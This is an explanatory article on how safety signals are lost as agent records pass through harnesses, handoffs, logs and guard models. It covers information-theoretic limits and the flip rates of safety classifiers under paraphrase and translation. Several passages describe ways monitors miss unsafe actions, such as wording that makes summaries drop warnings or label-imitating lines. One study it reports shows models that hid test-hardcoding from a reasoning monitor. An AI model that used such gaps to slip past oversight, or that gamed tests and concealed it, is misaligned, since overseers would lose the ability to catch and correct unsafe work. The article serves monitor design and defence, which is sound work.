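# Information loss at format boundaries in AI monitoring pipelines

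## How an agent's output reaches a monitor

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads its instructions, requests an action, reads the result and continues until it finishes the task. A monitor is a person, a fixed rule or another model that watches the agent and flags or blocks work that looks unsafe. The monitor relies on a record of the agent's work, which can differ from what actually happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its work with "Your flight has been booked", but only the booking database shows whether a reservation exists. Software and other models may also have reworded, shortened, re-encoded and copied the record before it reaches the monitor, and any of those steps can remove information the monitor needs.

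### The loop, the harness and the monitor

A language model on its own takes in text, outputs text and keeps no memory between calls. The software around it, called the harness, assembles its input, runs its tools and stores its history. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "harness" for the part that runs the agent loop and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", but notes that many products use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. The broad sense suits monitoring better because any part of that software can alter a record.

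*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model either writes a reply or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls, each of which lengthens the prompt. When the prompt passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version (compaction). Each item in the prompt is a small structured record. A "type" field separates messages from tool calls and tool results. Messages also have a "role" field, which indicates how much weight the model should give the content: system first, then developer, user and assistant.

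Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default to approve commands and file changes. Its "auto mode" hands those approvals to a guard model, a trained model that acts as a monitor and returns a verdict. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the guard model judges shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before the harness runs them. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness strips out the agent's own prose and everything the tools returned. Other monitors work from logs after the actions have run.

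Information can be lost at format boundaries, where software or a model rewrites, re-encodes or shortens it, or copies it into another structure. The part that matters is the safety signal, meaning anything in a record that helps a monitor tell safe from unsafe.

### One email, five records

In an invented example, a sales office runs two agents, and an employee tells the first one, "Go through today's supplier mail and get a customer notice ready. Ask me before anything goes out." The agent opens an email from a supplier, and the harness adds the email to the prompt as a tool result. The first four records here follow the format Bolin shows for Codex.

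```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": "From: d.reyes@halvorsen.example (outside)\nLabel: internal only\n\nThe K-40 will probably go up 12% on 1 March. This is not confirmed."
}
```

Every word is still there, but the structure has changed. In the mail system, the sender and the label were separate typed fields that the text of a message could not overwrite. Now they are in-band labels, lines in the same string as the body. If a sender wrote "Label: public" in the email, that line would look just like the real label.

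The first agent then writes a summary.

```json
{
  "type": "message",
  "role": "assistant",
  "content": [{"type": "output_text",
    "text": "Supplier news: the K-40 price goes up 12% on 1 March. Internal only."}]
}
```

The sender's address has gone, and so has "not confirmed". A probable increase has become a plain one.

Next comes the handoff, in which the first agent briefs the second. In Claude Code a second agent normally starts without the first one's conversation. Anthropic's documentation explains that the first agent passes it nothing except a prompt string, and advises developers to put any decisions the second agent needs into that string. In the sales office, the first agent writes this:

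```json
{
  "type": "message",
  "role": "user",
  "content": [{"type": "input_text",
    "text": "Email all K-40 customers: the price rises 12% on 1 March."}]
}
```

"Internal only" and the employee's condition about asking first are both gone. The role field has also changed meaning, because a brief written by a model now sits in the slot for a person's request. Anthropic describes the same effect in its own product, where such tasks "look fully authorized" to a guard model monitoring the second agent. Auto mode therefore also checks the brief when the first agent delegates the task, while the brief is still recognizable as an agent's choice.

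The second agent calls a tool.

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": "{\"to\":\"k40-customers\",\"subject\":\"K-40 price change\",\"body\":\"From 1 March the K-40 costs 12% more.\"}",
  "call_id": "call_02"
}
```

Nobody approved this email, but the record doesn't show this because the format has no field for approvals. A call that the employee had approved would look identical. Finally, the harness writes a log entry, and the monitor reads it.

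```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-03T10:42:07Z",
  "operation": "execute_tool",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "to": "k40-customers",
  "subject": "K-40 price change",
  "status": "ok"
}
```

The body of the email is now missing too. Entries with this little detail are common, and a standard allows them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, require the name of the operation for each model call but make the messages and system instructions opt-in, partly because they may contain personal data. Software that does record messages may truncate them.

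The monitor sees an office agent writing to customers about a price, which is routine for such an agent. Someone who could also read the original email and the employee's request would have stopped the agent for any of three reasons.

Moving the monitor closer to the action would recover some of the lost information. A guard model built like Claude Code's could compare the employee's "ask me before anything goes out" with the first agent's brief and flag the conflict. It could not flag the unconfirmed price, because it sees neither the email nor the summary. Anthropic knowingly accepts this limitation. If an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the guard model can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. In exchange, hostile text in a web page or file can't reach the guard model directly.

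A monitor does not always do better with more to read. When Anthropic gave the guard model the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for. Anthropic suspects that the agent's own framing influenced the verdicts. With tool calls alone, the guard model missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Other evidence favours showing monitors more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) credits a later improvement mainly to extra context, though this was a few facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public, rather than the full transcript.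 On attacks that the company had never seen, the guard model then caught about half of those it had previously missed.

### What destroys a signal

Safety signals fall into three kinds, and each has its own way of disappearing.

Some signals lie in the meaning of words, such as "not confirmed". They survive copying, file format changes and, usually, competent translation, but omission or loose rewording destroys them.

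A label attached to content, such as a sender field or an "internal only" tag, can survive any amount of rewording as long as software carries it alongside the text. The label is lost if the text is copied without its fields, even if every word is preserved.

A watermark is a slight statistical bias that a provider builds into a model's choice of words so that a detector can recognise the text later. It survives copying that strips every label, but a paraphrase can erase it while keeping every fact. If the supplier had written its email with a watermarked model, the first agent's one-line summary would most likely have removed the watermark.

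A pipeline can therefore preserve one kind of signal well and another badly, and a signal can change kind along the way. "Internal only" began as a label in the mail system, became words in the summary, and was then left out of the brief, because words are easily dropped.

A monitor can notice a missing approval only if approvals normally appear in the records, and often they don't. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and finds that logging systems record permissions less consistently than inputs and results. A note from the agent that "sales approved this" would be a poor substitute for a recorded approval. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates records that the harness emits from the agent's statements about itself, and treats those statements as the weakest evidence of how a result came about.

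### Accidental and provoked loss

The losses in the sales office were unintentional, since the first agent was only shortening a text and the logging software was only saving space. An outsider can also cause losses deliberately, by wording an email so that a summary is likely to leave out the awkward part, or by inserting a line that imitates a label. Claude Code defends against one version of this. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a second agent reports back, the harness searches the report for imitations of tags that only the harness should emit. It disarms each one with a backslash and puts a warning line at the top, without deleting any text.

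A sample of ordinary traffic gives a fair estimate of how often information is lost by accident, but a poor estimate of loss that an attacker provokes, because an attacker can keep trying variants until one works.

Network intrusion detectors, which scan traffic on its way to a computer for attacks, had this problem in the 1990s. Ptacek and Newsham argued in *Insertion, Evasion and Denial of Service* (1998) that the traffic alone doesn't contain enough information to show what will happen on the receiving machine. Large messages, for instance, travel in fragments that the receiver reassembles. None of the four commercial detectors they tested reassembled fragments correctly, so an attacker could split an attack into pieces that only the victim's machine would put together.

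Better engineering could fix that flaw, but *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) identifies two that it could not. If two fragments overlap and contain different data, some computers keep the first version and others the second, and the detector cannot determine which version the receiving computer will keep. An attacker can also set a packet's hop limit too low for it to reach its target, so that the detector processes data that the target never receives.

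Handley and colleagues proposed a traffic normaliser, a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites anything ambiguous so that the detector and the receiving computer interpret it the same way. They found more than 70 such corrections, some of which caused problems of their own. For example, raising the hop limit on every packet removes doubt about whether it will arrive, but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that depends on low limits. They also pointed out that an overloaded detector lets attacks pass unseen. An overloaded normaliser can cut connections instead, but an attacker may then overload it on purpose to shut out legitimate users.

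As in the network case, the second agent and the monitor work from different versions of events. The parallel is weaker when it comes to meaning, because network protocols have specifications that usually define what a packet means, while no specification does this for an email. A model that rewrote every message into a standard form for the monitor would add another format boundary. In the sales office, most of the text also never reaches the monitor, which is a simpler problem than ambiguity.

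### Recall, false positives and flips

Three measures describe how well a monitor copes. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when someone alters the input without altering its meaning. Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 records, and then judges them again after a model has reworded each one:

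| Cases | Flagged before rewording | Flagged after rewording | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| 900 safe | 18 | 18 | 20 |

Recall falls from 80% to 70%. The false-positive rate stays at 2% because the verdict changes on 20 safe cases, with ten newly flagged and ten no longer flagged. The overall flip rate is 4% (40 in 1,000), but among unsafe cases it is 20%. The rewording may not have caused all of these flips, because a guard model can give different verdicts on identical input. Running the unaltered records twice shows how many verdicts flip without any rewording.

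Anthropic reported a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, or about 40 wrongly blocked calls. Auto mode caught 83% of real actions that overstepped the user's wishes, but there were only 52 such actions, so a single case changes that figure by about two percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard model had identified the danger but then wrongly classified something the user had said as consent.

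Low recall doesn't by itself prove that information was lost. In a later study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a recall of 13.6%, compared with 937 (89%) for the guard model. The testers could see the whole command on the screen. Their attention seems to have declined, since they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. To measure how a format boundary affects detection, an evaluator has to give the same monitor the same cases in the formats used before and after the boundary.

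## How much a monitor can still detect after information is lost

Testing one monitor on records from before and after a format boundary shows how much the boundary reduces that monitor's performance. Information theory gives a limit that applies to every monitor. If a step in the pipeline removes the evidence that distinguishes unsafe actions from safe ones, even a better monitor can't recover it from the same output.

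### The data processing inequality

Let S be the true state of an action, safe or unsafe. Let Y be the full record of the action, and Z the version that reaches the monitor, such as a summary or a log entry. Before reading anything, an observer is uncertain about S. Entropy, written H(S), measures this uncertainty. It is 1 bit if the two states are equally likely and 0 if one of them is certain. Reading the record leaves a smaller uncertainty on average, written H(S|Y), and mutual information is the reduction:

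I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y)

Mutual information is zero if the record has no bearing on S, and equals H(S) if the record settles the matter.

The data processing inequality covers any Z that a person, program or model makes from Y without access to S:

I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;Y)

Processing a record Y into Z cannot add information about the true state S. Z contains as much information about S as Y does only if it keeps everything in Y that bears on S. A summary can therefore leave out any amount of irrelevant text without losing information about S.

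The same limit holds for error rates. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a short proof for agents that pass summaries to each other, and the proof also applies to monitors. Suppose a monitor reaches some error rate by reading summaries. Anyone with the full records could summarize them the same way, apply the monitor's rule and reach the same error rate. The lowest error rate possible with full records therefore can't be higher than the lowest possible with summaries.

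### What a lost marker costs

Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions are unsafe, and a marker, such as the phrase "without approval", appears in the records of 90 unsafe actions and 45 safe ones. A monitor that flags every marked record has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If a summariser then drops 40% of the markers at random, leaving 54 on unsafe actions and 27 on safe ones, recall falls to 54%.

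To regain its previous recall, the monitor has to flag some of the 919 unmarked summaries, which it cannot tell apart. Of these, 46 are unsafe, so catching 36 more unsafe actions means flagging about 78% of the unmarked summaries at random, including about 683 safe ones.

| What the monitor flags | Unsafe flagged (of 100) | Safe flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
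| Marked records, before the summary | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5% |
| Marked summaries | 54 | 27 | 54% | 3% |
| Marked summaries and 78% of the rest | 90 | 710 | 90% | 79% |

Two in three flags were correct before the summary. At the same recall afterwards, about one in nine is.

The uncertainty about S starts at 0.47 bits. The full record removes 0.27 bits and the summary only 0.13, so the summary loses about half of the information even though it keeps 60% of the markers. The loss is more than 40% because a missing marker is now weaker evidence that a record is safe. About one in 87 unmarked records was unsafe before the summary, compared with one in 20 afterwards.

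Losing information does less harm when the monitor can detect the loss. If the software had instead replaced the marker field with "removed" in a random 40% of all records, the monitor could have identified the 400 affected records. Flagging the marked records and 90% of those reading "removed" would then have restored recall to 90%, with a false-positive rate of 39% rather than 79%.

These figures assume that the marker is the only clue. Real summaries contain other clues, so a real monitor should do better than flagging at random.

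### Losses over several boundaries

If each boundary keeps a marker 95% of the time, independently of the others, two boundaries keep it about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and ten keep it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Small losses at ten boundaries therefore add up to the same loss as the summariser in the example.

An evaluator who tests ten boundaries separately on fresh text may find that each preserves 95% of markers, but the share that survives all ten depends on whether the losses are independent. If every boundary drops the same awkward phrasing, all the loss happens at the first boundary and 95% of markers arrive. If each drops a different 5% of the original markers, only half arrive. Testing the whole pipeline avoids the need to assume independence.

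The data processing inequality alone establishes only that no step can add information about the original. Attard (2026), in *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft-Matter Systems*, gives the conditions for a limit that shrinks by a factor at each step. Each step must depend only on the previous step's output, and its contraction coefficient, an upper limit on the share of information the step can pass on, must be below 1. If no coefficient exceeds p, at most pⁿ of the original information survives n steps. An exact copy has a coefficient of 1, so repeatedly copying a record in software does not lower the limit.

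*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) relates such caps to an erasure channel, which deletes its input with a fixed probability and leaves a visible gap. The blanked fields in the example work this way and keep exactly 60% of the information, or 0.16 bits, compared with 0.13 bits under silent omission.

A very long chain of handoffs can tolerate almost no information loss. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a task as a series of steps and handoffs that must all succeed. In a million-step task, each handoff can fail only about once in a million times. They cite a system that completed a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. At each step, it passed on the exact position of every disk instead of a summary, which would have lost information.

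### Information gap and elicitation error

A monitor can miss evidence that survives every boundary. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) study monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The notation here differs from theirs. Z is the reasoning, X is the prompt and S is what the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

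Their first result limits what the reasoning can contribute. An ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning can be more accurate than an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt, but by no more than

√(2 · I(S;Z|X))

where I(S;Z|X) is the information that the reasoning adds to the prompt, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the reasoning adds nothing about S, it can't help. Otherwise the limit is loose. Applied to the full records in the marker example, it would allow a gain of 61 percentage points, when the actual gain is 4.5. Flagging the marked records gets 94.5% of verdicts right, and flagging nothing at all gets 90%.

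A second bound gives the minimum information needed to reach a target accuracy. If safe and unsafe are equally likely, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.12 bits, 90% requires 0.53 and 99% requires 0.92. The last few points of accuracy require a lot of information, so a small loss matters most to a monitor that has to be highly reliable.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal one. If ε measures how far a monitor's probabilities are from the ideal monitor's, its accuracy falls short by at most √(2ε). Anwar and colleagues prove that ε is no larger than the sum of two errors:

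- The *information gap* is the monitor's error in predicting, from the prompt and the reasoning, what the agent will do.
- The *elicitation error* is its error in judging an action once it knows what the action is.

Suppose the second agent in the sales office writes, "I'll let the K-40 customers know." If a monitor predicts that the agent will draft an email when it is about to send one, the monitor has an information gap. If it predicts that the agent will send the email but doesn't recognise that the employee had to approve it, the monitor makes an elicitation error. Claude Code's guard model made the same kind of error when it wrongly classified users' remarks as consent.

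The term "information gap" refers to information that the monitor receives but fails to interpret. Information removed at a format boundary is a separate loss, which lowers the accuracy of even the ideal monitor. Training a monitor on examples of the agent's work can narrow the information gap, and a larger monitor or more computing time can reduce elicitation error, but none of these can restore information that the boundary removed, such as a deleted warning.

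Anwar and colleagues also trained small Qwen models on three tasks that could be passed by cheating. In the coding task, a program earned full reward if it passed two visible tests, even if it failed a third, hidden test. In the maths task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third task, the model translated theorems into the formal language Lean, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a meaningless one. Another Qwen model read the prompt and the trained model's reasoning and judged whether the answer was a cheat.

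The researchers compared three rewards. One paid only for the task, and another also paid the model when the monitor found nothing wrong. The third added a bonus for informative reasoning, which grew as the model's output became easier to predict from its own reasoning than from the reasoning in a group of 16 attempts at the same prompt. Each cell shows the monitor's accuracy at the end of training, followed by the share of answers that cheated:

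| Task | Task reward only | Plus reward for passing the monitor | Plus information bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 92% / 96% | 28% / 72% | 89% / 12% |
| Maths | 32% / 99% | 6% / 97% | 94% / 1% |
| Lean | 16% / 85% | 1% / 98% | 51% / 26% |

When rewarded only for the task, the coding model openly wrote that it would hardcode the results, and the monitor caught it. A model also rewarded for passing the monitor described a sensible general method but then hardcoded the answers. In maths and Lean, the model's reasoning didn't reveal the cheating even without the reward for passing the monitor. When cheating is hidden this way, the evidence is missing before any software processes the record, because the agent never writes it down.

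The accuracy figures in the last column mainly show that the models cheated less, not that the monitor would catch the cheating that remained. A monitor that labelled every answer honest would have scored about 88% in coding, 99% in maths and 74% in Lean, matching or beating the real monitor in all three. Better evidence comes from a separate model that graded how fully the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. Models given the bonus scored 2.6 in coding and 2.5 in Lean, compared with 1.7 and 1.0 for models rewarded for passing the monitor. In maths, the bonus barely changed the score.

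More information does not guarantee a better monitor, either. In another experiment, a model earned reward for solving equations while making the monitor predict a wrong answer. In one of five runs with the information bonus, the model developed reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had the highest measured information, because the measure depends on the model's own ability to use its reasoning. The information gap was also large. The reasoning didn't serve the model well, as its accuracy on the equations collapsed.

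### When a shorter record helps

The data processing inequality applies to ideal readers, who know every relevant probability and have unlimited time to compute. Processing can help a more limited reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could in principle extract everything in it, so decryption adds no information in the sense used above, but it makes the message usable to everyone else. The paper defines "usable information" relative to what a given reader can compute, and processing can increase it.

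The concept of usable information may explain OpenAI's finding that a model's reasoning can be a better guide for monitors than its actions and outputs. Anwar and colleagues point out that reasoning can make explicit what a limited monitor would otherwise have to work out from the code.

Removing irrelevant data can also help a monitor that has learned from few examples. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that processing data before classification can help a classifier trained on a limited number of examples, though it never helps an ideal one. Their trained classifier estimates the average of each of two classes and assigns each case to the nearer average. Many irrelevant measurements make these estimates poor. With 1,000 measurements per case, ten training examples per class and averages four standard deviations apart, their formula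 gives an error rate of about 30%. Reducing the data to 100 measurements that preserve the whole difference between the averages cuts the error rate to about 10%. The ideal classifier's error rate is 2.3% in both cases. The gain depends on preserving that difference, and a careless summary may lose some of it.

Language models also handle long inputs less reliably. Anchan and Sen gave a 20-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems preceded by unrelated text. The share of answers that failed rose from 5.5% with almost no added text to 29.5% with about 63,000 tokens (word fragments) of it. The arithmetic was hardly any worse, but a quarter of the answers lacked the final line the instructions asked for. A guard model with the same weakness might reach the right verdict but not report it in the format the harness expects.

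In a second test, the model kept a running balance over a list of transactions. On lists of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, agents that each handled five transactions and then passed on a short note did better than a single agent that kept the whole history. Losing some information in the notes hurt performance less than keeping the long history did.

Sometimes a model needs more reasoning tokens to recover information that is still present. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code and asked for one entry. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and all 25 with a limit of 32,768. An evaluator who saw only the first score might have concluded that the format had lost information.

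Shortening is safer when the writer knows what the reader will need. In a smaller version of the table task, Chu and Shen allowed only 64 tokens of messages. A sender that hadn't received the question had to send as many entries as would fit, and the reader got 74 of 100 answers right. When the reader could send its question first, it got all 100 right. A monitor that can query the original record has the same advantage over one that receives a summary written in advance.

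### What a second source can restore

The inequality limits what the monitor can learn from Z alone. A source that doesn't pass through Y, such as the airline booking database, can add information that Y never contained. *PACE* (2026) lists external tools as one way groups of agents can get around the limit.

A second copy of the same record can also help if it loses different information. In the marker example, if a separate log also keeps each marker 60% of the time, independently of the summary, at least one of the two keeps a given marker 84% of the time, and recall rises from 54% to about 76%. A log made from the summary can't restore any markers the summary lost.

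A monitor can also combine two sources to detect something it couldn't detect from either alone, such as the conflict between the employee's request and the first agent's brief in the sales office. Chu and Shen describe a similar case, in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can only report a 50% chance that the connectors match, and combining the reports doesn't show whether they do. If the agents share the connector types instead, they can tell whether the two match.

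In a test on 60 combinations of orders and products, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while passing on the underlying facts gave it in all 60. In a related task with nine settings, the loss from sharing only probabilities came within 0.020 nats of the theoretical prediction for the larger of two Qwen models. The same loss can occur when several monitors each watch part of an agent's work and pass on only a suspicion score. Each score may be low and correct for the part its monitor saw, and no way of combining the scores will then reveal a conflict between the parts.

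## Safety classifiers on reworded and translated text

Guard models sometimes return different verdicts on a text and a faithful paraphrase of it, so a format boundary can weaken detection even when it preserves every fact. How often the verdict changes depends on the guard model, the kind of rewording and how researchers count the changes.

### From text to verdict

Many guard models are language models that answer a fixed question. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five guards a prompt that lists 16 categories of unsafe content, such as malware and fraud, followed by the conversation. The prompt asks for a first line that reads either "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing that word, the model assigns a number to every token it could write next. If a is the number for "safe" and b the number for "unsafe", the safety score is

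p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Software compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5, which amounts to picking the likelier word.

Every word of the input affects a and b. Training on labelled examples teaches the guard to order a and b correctly for those examples, but doesn't require two sentences with the same meaning to score alike. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard scores "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. Both are refusals, but a − b drops from 3.9 to −0.4 and the verdict changes to unsafe, perhaps because the second sentence contains the word "unsafe".

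Guards can also learn to detect a cue that often accompanies harm instead of the harm itself. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions, and had models and people check that the intent stayed the same. Llama Guard 3, set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, flagged 15% of the indirect versions, 77% of the direct ones and 94% of the blunt ones. Karne then left the text of some indirect requests unchanged and shifted the internal activations of another guard, Qwen3Guard, by the average difference between indirect and blunt wording, which raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes the opposite shortcut, in which guards treat refusal wording as a sign of safety although the harmful content hasn't changed. An agent that summarises a record in polite,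 general terms could unintentionally soften it in a similar way.

### Flip rates on paraphrased answers

Pinneri and Louizos took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech, and had a small language model answer them and reword each answer several times. The same model then discarded rewordings that it judged to have changed the meaning. They tested two sizes each of Meta's LLaMA Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. An answer counts as flipped if at least one of its rewordings gets the opposite verdict. The table groups answers by the score of the original wording:

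| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

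The high rates in the first column probably rest on few cases. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the number of answers in each bin, but the percentages set a minimum. A rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500 safe answers, because a single flip among fewer would give a higher rate. The unsafe groups could be tiny. When the researchers split answers at 0.5 instead, 59.09% of those that LLaMA Guard 8B had scored unsafe flipped. The smallest group that gives this figure is 22 answers, 13 of which flipped. For a group that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 77%.

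If LLaMA Guard 8B scored 22 of 1,600 answers as unsafe, and 0.54% of the rest flipped, then only about 1.3% of all answers flipped. The paper's average for this guard is 44.5% because it weights the three bins equally. The 1.3% figure better reflects how often phrasing changes a verdict in this traffic. Flips in the unsafe group still matter most for monitoring, since they can let harmful text through.

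Counting an answer as flipped when any of its rewordings flips also raises the flip rates. If an answer had ten rewordings, each with an independent 10% chance of flipping, it would count as flipped 65% of the time.

Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs the filtering model accepted at its default setting were ones people had rated as nearly equivalent. A stricter setting raised this to 92%, but the model then found less than 7% of the true paraphrases. In one of the paper's examples, rewording "Don't let anyone in" as the milder "Prevent any unauthorized access" raises LLaMA Guard 8B's safety score from 0.21 to 0.90.

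Poor paraphrases don't explain all of the score differences, because differences also appeared among refusals that Pinneri and Louizos wrote and checked by hand. LLaMA Guard 8B gave "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" an average score of 0.98 across prompts, but on at least one prompt its score differed from the standard refusal's by 0.99, almost the whole scale.

### Training for consistent verdicts

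Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all rewordings of an answer similar scores. Their method needs no human labels. For each set of rewordings, it computes one target score and adjusts a small number of added weights to move every score towards that target.

When the target was the mean, the guards drifted towards calling everything safe, which prevents flips but lowered accuracy on a human-labelled benchmark by about 1%. The researchers instead chose a target that depends on how the scores are spread. If a few rewordings score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so a few favourable phrasings can't pull it up. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are balanced, it is the 40th.

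With this target, the average flip rate over the three bins fell from 36% to 15% across the six guards, and accuracy improved for five of them. LLaMA Guard 8B's accuracy, for example, rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

The binned average can fall without any verdict becoming more stable. In the paper's test of temperature scaling, ShieldGemma 9B's binned average fell from 30% to 1% because answers moved between bins, but no verdict changed. Temperature scaling divides a − b by a constant, which moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it.

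Splitting the answers at 0.5 avoids this problem. For all six guards, training reduced flips among answers scored unsafe, but for five of them it increased flips among answers scored safe. For LLaMA Guard 8B, the flip rate fell from 59% to 50% among unsafe answers and rose from 0.54% to 1.59% among safe ones. That would be about two fewer flips among the 22 unsafe answers and 17 more among the 1,578 safe ones. A monitor's operator might accept this tradeoff, because the extra flips mostly risk false alarms. The results were similar on styles absent from the training data, such as legalese and pirate talk. Flips among answers confidently scored unsafe fell for every guard, while flips among those confidently scored safe rose for three of the six.

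A classifier can give the same verdict on every rewording and translation of a text and still be wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as training for agreement without labelled answers, so the objective alone does not distinguish a stable error from a stable correct verdict.

Labels can supply that distinction. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 labelled cases into prompts, responses, conversations and records of one or more agents. Existing guards for prompts and responses did very badly on agent records. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 score of 7.3 out of 100, where F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Training on the varied formats, with extra terms for agreement and confidence, raised a small guard's average F1 from 24 to 69 on three benchmarks with unfamiliar agent records or safety policies,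 and barely affected its results on ordinary prompts and responses. Training on the same data without the extra terms reached 56, so most of the gain came from the variety of formats.

Karne's results also support training on varied, labelled examples. Training Qwen3Guard on all three versions of each harmful request raised its recall from 24% to 98% on requests that a target model would answer, but caused more false alarms on harmless text. When the training data also included harmless requests in the same range of wordings, recall was 89%. Adding harmless prompts that look dangerous worked less well and undid the gains on other benchmarks.

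Moving the threshold takes less work than retraining, but it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five guards on rewordings of 150 harmless prompts from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms. At their default thresholds, the guards rejected between 5% and 92% of the rewordings. Setting a threshold for each prompt narrowed the range to 11–23%, but detection of real attacks fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

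### Agent guards and translated requests

A guard that judges an agent's actions has more evidence than the wording of a single text. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide before each tool call whether the agent may proceed. The test set had 1,220 labelled steps, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, which came from 58 user instructions for simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. They reworded each instruction in English in six ways, including typing errors and a version written by a person, and translated it into five languages. They kept all tool calls, tool results and labels byte-for-byte identical.

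Because a guard can change its verdict for trivial reasons, the researchers also tested a placebo edit, which adds a space at the end of the instruction and collapses double spaces. This may change the tokens the guard receives, but a reader would not notice it. Subtracting the placebo's flip rate gives an estimate of the effect of wording or language. The open model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts on the placebo and between 12.4% and 14.9% on the English rewordings. After subtraction, the average effect of rewording was only 0.6 percentage points, though without the placebo the model would have looked highly sensitive to paraphrase.

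No general-purpose guard exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points when the researchers averaged over the English rewordings. Translation had more effect. The table gives six of the guards, with flip rates above placebo averaged over the rewordings or languages:

| Guard | Placebo flips | English rewording | Translation | Errors after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points | No change |
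| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | +0.6 | +0.9 | No significant change |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2% | +0.5 | +2.2 | Up to 5.0 points more safe steps blocked |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 1.2% | +0.5 | +1.8 | Recall 3.1 to 7.4 points lower |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5% | +1.4 | +3.4 | From 3.6 points more safe steps blocked (German) to 2.2 fewer (Swahili) |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6% | +3.5 | +7.7 | 3.8 to 7.6 points fewer safe steps blocked |

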